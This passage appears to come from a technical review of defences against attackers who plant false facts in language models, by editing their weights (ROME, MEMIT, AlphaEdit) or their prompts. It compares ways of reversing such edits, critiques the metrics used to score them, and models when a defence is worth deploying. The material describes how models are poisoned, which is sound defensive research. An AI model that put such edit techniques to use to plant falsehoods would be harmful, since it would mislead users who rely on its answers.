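| GPT-J | 11.57 | 4.66 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.07 | 9.70 | 6.17 | 1.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.99 | 4.84 | 3.41 | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.53 |

Removing one component almost completely repaired GPT2-XL, while GPT-J needed two removed. Llama 3 recovered gradually, and Qwen still had 17% of its initial divergence after 15 components were removed. For Qwen, the planted answer survived in about a quarter of cases and the standard deviation was twice the mean, so the average probably combines facts that recovered well with facts that didn't.

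At the best setting for each model, the repair restored the original next token for 94.5% of edits on GPT2-XL, 80.0% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% on Qwen. Removing the planted answer was easier than restoring the old one. With 15 components removed from GPT-J, only 2% of the planted answers remained, but 21% of the outputs still differed from the original. Some differences were harmless, such as "footballer" for "soccer player" on GPT2-XL, but others changed the fact. For example, Llama 3 originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, the edit changed it to Belgian, and the repaired model answered "the United States".

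The repair seems to do little harm elsewhere. An edited Llama 3 scored about the same on six language tests before and after the repair, though its scores were not compared with the original model's. In another test, GPT-J continued 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens with 0 to 15 components removed from a matrix. Across the 16 settings, it produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage when the matrix was unedited and 2.46 when it was edited. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. Unusually varied output when components are removed can therefore be a sign that a matrix has been edited.

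The defender must also decide how many components to remove, and the best number depends heavily on the editing method. For MEND edits on GPT2-XL, removing one component restored 74% of the original answers, but removing three restored only 20%. For AlphaEdit edits, the best result on GPT2-XL was 81%, which required removing 475 components. On Llama 3 it was 64%, which required removing 2,162, more than half of the components in each matrix. The researchers could find these numbers because they had the original answers for comparison. A defender who doesn't know the editing method would largely have to guess how many components to remove.

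### Reversing some edits and keeping others

An altered model may also contain edits worth keeping, such as one that corrects the president's name. Deleting the largest components removes these edits too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits while leaving the others alone.

Their method takes the largest 256 components on GPT2-XL, or 512 on larger models, and multiplies every entry of the components' singular vectors by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. It then stretches each vector back to its original length. If a vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gates are 1 and 0.1, the product is (0.6, 0.08), which becomes about (0.99, 0.13) after stretching. The component keeps its size, but the vector's second entry is almost gone. This can separate two edits only if they depend on different entries,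 which is the hypothesis behind the method.

Training adjusts the gates to minimise

L = λ_ref L_ref + λ_int L_int

The first term is a KL divergence that pulls the answers for the chosen facts towards a target. Since the original model is missing, the target comes from the edited model with all the selected components deleted. The second term penalises changes to the layer's output except at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME makes its edit. Without this second term, the share of other edits that survived on GPT2-XL fell from 74% to 23%.

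Jiang and colleagues planted 100 CounterFact facts with ROME and reversed 50 of them. They compared their gates with deleting all the selected components and with using AlphaEdit to restore the 50 original facts. The table gives the share of matching next tokens and the KL divergence on reworded queries, measured against the original model for reversed facts and the edited model for retained facts.

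| Model | Method | Reversed, match (%) | Reversed, KL | Retained, match (%) | Retained, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Delete components | 95 | 0.010 | 21 | 4.381 |
| | Edit back | 85 | 0.125 | 85 | 0.112 |
| | Gates | 96 | 0.022 | 74 | 0.497 |
| Mistral 7B | Delete components | 84 | 0.081 | 31 | 3.131 |
| | Edit back | 81 | 0.130 | 94 | 0.020 |
| | Gates | 84 | 0.103 | 90 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B | Delete components | 79 | 0.222 | 31 | 4.756 |
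| | Edit back | 76 | 0.284 | 91 | 0.053 |
| | Gates | 76 | 0.336 | 84 | 0.239 |

The gates kept far more of the other edits than deletion did, but editing the facts back kept even more. On zsRE, however, the gates preserved 77% of the retained facts on GPT2-XL and 93% on Mistral, compared with 47% and 77% for editing back. Each figure averages only two runs, so small differences mean little. When the researchers reversed one CounterFact edit at a time on Llama 2 7B, editing back did slightly better on both measures. Reversing a single edit may be the more common need, since an attacker can do harm with one planted fact.

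Reworded queries also make the reversal look more complete than it is. The gates learned from those wordings, and many edits had never fully carried over to the reworded queries. Before any repair, the edited models gave the original next token for 21% to 31% of them. On the exact wording used to plant the facts, the models gave the original next token after reversal for 59% of queries on GPT2-XL, 49% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3, with KL divergences of 0.66, 1.42 and 2.22. That is a large improvement on the 0% to 5% before reversal, but about half of the planted facts still didn't return to their original answers.

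Separating the edits becomes harder as they accumulate. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 edits, again reversing 50. They left out ROME, which performs poorly after so many successive edits, and used SimIE, which corrects ROME's updates for earlier ones. These are the results for the gates on reworded CounterFact queries:

| Model | Editing method | Reversed, match (%) | Reversed, KL | Retained, match (%) | Retained, KL |
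|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | SimIE | 92 | 0.061 | 36 | 1.576 |
| | MEMIT | 79 | 0.124 | 61 | 0.791 |
| | AlphaEdit | 80 | 0.127 | 76 | 0.331 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimIE | 81 | 0.256 | 63 | 0.917 |
| | MEMIT | 30 | 6.118 | 28 | 10.985 |
| | AlphaEdit | 55 | 0.722 | 44 | 2.134 |

After 1,000 SimIE edits to GPT2-XL, using the gates to reverse 50 of them changed the next token for about 610 of the other 950 facts. After 100 edits, the gates had preserved 73% of the retained facts. Editing back preserved 75% after 1,000 edits, but restored only 78% of the facts chosen for reversal, compared with 92% for the gates. Neither method worked on MEMIT edits to Llama 3, where editing back left the retained facts unchanged but restored none of the chosen ones.

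Selective reversal also requires the defender to know which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already found them, and they don't test what happens when it is wrong.

### Compared with reversing an in-context edit

The two kinds of reversal suit different defenders. Anyone who has downloaded an altered model can repair its weights, but a customer who uses it through an API can't. The table compares using a reversal token with deleting components.

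| | Reversal token, for an in-context edit | Deleting components, for a weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole model for training, and control over the token's place in each prompt | The edited matrices, with permission to change them |
| What the defender must know | Where the edit ends and the query begins | Which matrices to repair and how many components to delete |
| How long the fix lasts | One query | Until somebody changes the weights again |
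| Evidence of tampering | The prompt, if somebody kept a record | The edited matrix, until the repair overwrites it |

Repairing the weights protects every later user of that copy, but other copies of the altered model remain altered. An investigator should save the altered file before repairing it, because the repair removes the components that reveal the edit.

On GPT-J and Llama, deleting components restored the original next token about as often as a single continuous reversal token did. On GPT2-XL, deletion restored it 94.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the reversal token. The tests of the two methods used different samples of facts and different versions of Llama, and the deletion scores are for the number of deleted components that worked best on each model.

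A defender can undo most single ROME edits on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 using only the altered weights. Mao and colleagues therefore overgeneralise in EditRisk-Bench when they state that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. The reversal test they describe covers only in-context edits. Their statement is more accurate for Qwen, and for models that have accumulated hundreds of edits in several layers.

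## Checking the defended output against the unedited one

A tester can judge a reversal by running the clean prompt and the defended prompt on the same model and comparing the outputs. People who need the defence cannot make this comparison during an attack. They have to rely on a laboratory score instead, so it is important to know what that score measures.

### Matching accuracy and KL divergence

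Youssef and colleagues judge a reversal by its matching accuracy:

matching accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

N is the number of queries, yᵢ is the original output for query i, and ŷᵢ is the output when the prompt contains both the edit and the reversal token. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, so a perfect defence scores 1, or 100%. The comparison uses only the most probable next token, to avoid generating complete answers.

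KL divergence, by contrast, measures changes that leave the top token the same, but it barely increases when two nearly tied tokens swap places. The table shows two invented cases for the Darrieux query, with the probabilities of "French", "English" and "German" in that order.

| Original output | Defended output | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | Yes | 0.40 |
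| 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.19 | No | 0.0002 |

Matching accuracy counts the upper example as a success. That is fair if the software always picks the most probable token, because the user then gets "French". But if the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the user gets "English" 44% of the time. Matching accuracy counts the lower example as a failure, although the model behaves almost exactly as it did before.

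The two measures can also rank real methods differently. When Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 of 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 8B on zsRE, their gates restored the original next token for 73% of the reversed facts, compared with 61% for editing the facts back. But editing them back gave a better (lower) KL divergence, 0.30 against 0.49. A few bad failures can dominate the mean KL divergence. When they reversed CounterFact edits to the same model one at a time, the gates' KL divergence averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.23, so most outputs must have been close to the original and a few very far from it.

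KL divergence isn't symmetric, so figures from different studies aren't always comparable. Youssef and colleagues put the defended output first in their training loss, while *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* puts the original first. Youssef and colleagues don't report KL divergence for their results, so their only evidence for reversal is matching accuracy.

### What a first-token match misses

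Comparing one token works well when the answer starts with a distinctive word such as "French". It works less well when the model starts with a word that could lead anywhere. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* prints short outputs from before a weight edit and after its repair, and they show errors in both directions:

| Prompt | Original output | Output after repair | First token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
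| Tim Tebow plays | for the New York Mets | for the New York Jets | Same | Different team |
| Malha, in | the state of São | the north of the country | Same | Different place |
| David Beckham is a professional | soccer player who plays for | footballer who plays for the | Different | Same |
| Core 2 was created by | the same team that brought | the same team that brought | Same | No name given |

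Comparing whole answers would catch the changes of team and place, but it needs a rule for differences in wording, because an exact comparison would reject "footballer". A person or a second model could compare the meanings, but this takes more work and introduces its own mistakes. If the software picks tokens at random, even two runs of the same clean prompt will often differ, so a tester should first measure how often that happens and judge the defence against that rate.

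Jiang and colleagues tested whether correcting the first token is enough to restore the original model's output. They took models with CounterFact facts edited into their weights, made each one start with the token the original model would have produced, and let it continue for up to ten tokens. Between 37% and 57% of the continuation then agreed with the original model's, depending on the model and the editing method. When the edited models chose their own first token, it matched the original model's in only 0% to 7% of cases. They conclude that the first token strongly influences the rest, and that training on it alone is an effective way to reverse an edit.

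The figures support a weaker conclusion. Even with the right first token, roughly half of the continuation differed. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how much of it would have matched without the forced token, so the token's contribution is unknown. But many of the differences may be harmless. When asked to complete a sentence about restaurants around Hamilton Heights, the original Llama 3 8B named "the famous Sylvia's Restaurant". The edited model listed Subway, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell. The repaired model named "the famous Sylvia's" and described it in different words from the original. The repaired answer is as good as the original, but much of it would count as wrong in a token-by-token comparison.

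### The original answer and the true answer

Matching accuracy measures whether a defence restores the original output, not whether that output is true. Restoring it gives a true answer when the model has stored the right fact and the edit plants a false one, but not when the stored fact is out of date. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gives the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Olaf Scholz", and an edit that corrects this to "Friedrich Merz". If a wrapper made that correction through the prompt, a successful reversal would bring back "Olaf Scholz" and give the user a wrong answer.

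The original output may also have been wrong or failed to answer the prompt. The same paper includes the prompt "Dominique Lapierre, speaker of", which is meant to be completed with a language. Qwen 2.5 7B continued with "the French National Assembly", apparently reading "speaker" as a political office. After an edit and its repair, the model gave the same continuation, which counts as a perfect match. A change from a false answer to a true one counts against the defence.

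High matching accuracy therefore guarantees little about whether the answers are true. Suppose a model's original answers are right 70% of the time and a defence restores 84% of them. The other 16% could all have changed from true to false, leaving 54% of answers correct, or from false to true, leaving 86% correct.

Restoring the original is still a reasonable goal for a defence. The tester needs no answer key, and the defence doesn't have to decide what is true, which is much harder. But the tests so far make this goal look safer than it is. Youssef and colleagues describe CounterFact's new facts as false, so undoing an edit was never a mistake in their experiments. A fuller test would mix planted falsehoods with honest corrections and score each answer against both the original output and a dated answer key.

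### Side effects on clean prompts

Users may have to attach the reversal token to every query, so Youssef and colleagues also compared the model's outputs on clean prompts with and without the token. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that stayed the same, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Continuous, mean | Continuous, best | Discrete, mean | Discrete, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
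| GPT2-XL | 84.3 (1.7) | 86.2 | 74.6 (4.0) | 79.4 |
| GPT-J | 86.3 (1.1) | 87.6 | 69.7 (4.2) | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5 (1.2) | 92.6 | 75.7 (3.4) | 79.7 |

According to the study's abstract, continuous tokens have "minimal impact on unedited prompts". This understates their effect, since they changed about one answer in six on GPT2-XL and one in twelve on Llama 3.1. Training several tokens and keeping the best would not help much, since the best results are only one or two percentage points above the mean.

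Some of the changes to the answers probably come from putting anything in front of a short query. On Llama 3.1, even the ineffective discrete tokens changed 24% of the answers. The continuous tokens changed 8.5%, presumably because the second term of their loss penalises such changes.

These figures don't measure how much harm the changes did. A switch from "soccer player" to "footballer" counts the same as a switch from "French" to "German", and some wrong answers may have become right. The clean prompts were queries without any added context, so the scores don't measure the loss of useful context either.

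### Near-perfect scores on MQuAKE

Youssef and colleagues ran a second test on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that each require several facts to answer. MQuAKE has no demonstrations of the kind IKE uses, so they wrote edit prompts as lists of questions with false answers. In their example, the broadcaster of *Grey's Anatomy* is the BBC, the BBC's director is Narendra Modi, Modi is an Australian citizen, and the capital of Australia is Oderzo. The list ends with a question that combines these claims and the planted answer, "Oderzo".

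The table gives matching accuracy for continuous tokens. The averages cover one to ten tokens.

| Model | No token (%) | One token (%) | Ten tokens (%) | MQuAKE average (%) | CounterFact average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.0 | 78.7 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-J | 0.5 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 83.7 |

The score of 78.7% for one token on GPT2-XL is a mean that includes a failed run. Together with the best score and standard deviation, it fits four runs at about 98% and one at about 3%.

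Youssef and colleagues attribute the lower score on Llama 3.1 to the multi-hop edits, which they say make it harder for larger models to resist the edited answer. This explanation isn't very convincing, because GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion, a small difference for a gap of 36 points. The printed edit prompt also contains the final question and its planted answer, so the model can copy the answer without combining any facts.

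A generic first token would explain the results at least as well. A model without conversational training often doesn't answer a bare question directly, and may instead start a new line or begin with a word such as "The". Jiang and colleagues print two edited models' outputs for a question asking which continent Kolobar Nunatak was found on. Llama 3 8B began with "Africa", while GPT2-XL began with "The answer is that it is a city in the". If GPT-J's original output starts with the same token for almost every MQuAKE question, a reversal token that made the model produce that token would score close to 100% without recovering any stored facts.

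The near-zero scores without a reversal token don't rule this out, because the edit prompt shows the model answers that come straight after the question. The GPT-J scores also look suspiciously consistent. A single token matched every original output in all five runs, while on CounterFact the best of 50 runs reached 84.3%. If Llama 3.1 more often starts with the answer itself, its first tokens would vary more, and its 64% would be the more informative result.

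This is an inference, since Youssef and colleagues don't report the original first tokens. A tester could easily check it by counting how often the most common first token appears among the original outputs, which is the score a defence would get by always producing that token. CounterFact is probably less prone to the problem because many of its prompts are unfinished sentences that call for a name or a place, but outputs such as "the state of São" show that it can occur there too.

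Youssef and colleagues present the test as a check on whether their reversal tokens generalise, but they don't say whether they reused the tokens trained on CounterFact or trained new ones on MQuAKE. The results show that the defence can transfer to a different style of edit prompt only if the tokens were reused. Otherwise, they show just that the training method works on a second dataset. Perfect scores in every run seem more likely if the tokens were trained on MQuAKE, but they don't prove that they were.

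### The retest in EditRisk-Bench

Mao and colleagues call their analysis of defences preliminary. They show the matching accuracy from their 2026 retest of prompt-based reversal only in a chart and do not discuss individual values.

Mao and colleagues' verdict that recovery was partial and unstable sounds much less favourable than the 80% in the founding study's abstract. It doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because it also fairly describes how continuous tokens performed on GPT2-XL. But it weakens the case for relying on a reversal token in practice, because a second group of researchers didn't find the technique dependable. Their discussion of reversal doesn't cover side effects on clean prompts, so the founding study still has the only published figures for those.

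### When a reversal token pays

Whether a token does more good than harm depends on how many prompts are edited. For Llama 3.1, continuous tokens restored on average 83.7% of edited outputs and left 91.5% of clean outputs unchanged. Without any defence, 0.6% of edited outputs matched the original. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 queries were edited, the token would restore about 42 of the edited outputs and change about 81 of the 950 clean ones.

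- With no defence, all 950 clean queries match, and the edited ones add 0.3 on average, for a total of about 950.
- With the token always on, 950 × 0.915 ≈ 869 clean queries match, and 50 × 0.837 ≈ 42 edited ones, for a total of 911.
- With the token applied only after an alarm from the top-ten detector, about 933 clean queries and 36 edited ones match, for a total of 969.

The last calculation uses the detector's recall of 86.1% and its false-alarm rate of 21.3%. The detector catches 43 of the 50 edits, and the token reverses 36 of those. It also flags 202 clean queries, and the token changes the answer to about 17 of them. Each flagged query must run twice, because the detector needs the output of the first run. Youssef and colleagues suggest this combination of detection and reversal but don't report testing it.

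So when 5% of prompts are edited, leaving the token on all the time is worse than having no defence. The table shows the same calculation for other percentages of edited prompts.

| Share of prompts edited | No defence | Token always on | Token after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 914 | 979 |
| 5% | 950 | 911 | 969 |
| 10% | 901 | 907 | 956 |
| 40% | 602 | 884 | 878 |

To find the break-even point, let h be the share of clean answers that the defence changes and g the share of edited answers that it restores beyond those that match anyway. The defence pays if the share of edited prompts p satisfies

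p > h / (h + g)

With the token always on, h is 0.085 and g is 0.831, so the threshold is about 9.3%. With the detector, h falls to 0.213 × 0.085 ≈ 0.018 and g to 0.861 × 0.831 ≈ 0.715, so the threshold falls to about 2.5%. When more than about 37% of prompts are edited, the always-on token does better than the gated one, because the edits that the detector misses then outweigh the harm it avoids on clean prompts.

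The gated result assumes that the detector's errors and the token's errors are independent, but they may be related. If the detector mostly flags confident outputs, its false alarms will fall on answers that a token can't easily change, and the defence will do less damage than calculated. In the most favourable case, the token changes none of the flagged clean answers, and the total for 50 edited queries rises from 969 to 986. In the least favourable case, the detector flags every clean answer that the token would change, and the total falls to 905, well below the total with no defence. Testing the detector and the token together would give a measured total instead of this range.

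The advantage of gating would also be smaller if honest context triggers the detector, because the false-alarm rate would then be higher.

### Counting planted answers as worse

So far, a planted answer that survives counts the same as a clean answer that changes by accident. Most people would disagree with that. An attacker chooses the planted answer for its effect, and it may concern a vaccine or a bank account, whereas an accidental change may be no more than a different word for the same thing. If a planted answer is w times as bad as an accidental change, the condition becomes

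p > h / (h + w × g)

| Weight of a planted answer | Always on beats no defence above | Gated beats no defence above | Always on beats gated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.6% |

When the weight w is large, each threshold is roughly inversely proportional to it. At a weight of 10, the always-on token is worth using if just over 1% of prompts are edited, and it beats the gated version above 5.5%. A service that answers medical questions could therefore reasonably leave the token on at an attack rate where a trivia app should not use one at all.

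The table counts every failed reversal as a surviving planted answer, but an unknown number of failures produce a third answer instead. The best available evidence on the split comes from weight edits. After *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* removed 15 components from Llama 3 8B, 80% of the original answers had returned and 6.5% of the planted answers remained, which leaves about 14% that were neither. If failed reversals of in-context edits divide in the same way, users would still receive only about 5 of every 100 planted answers when the token is used, rather than 16. This would have little effect on the decision to use the token, because giving the third answers a weight of 1 would lower the always-on threshold at a weight of 10 from 1.0% to 0.9%.
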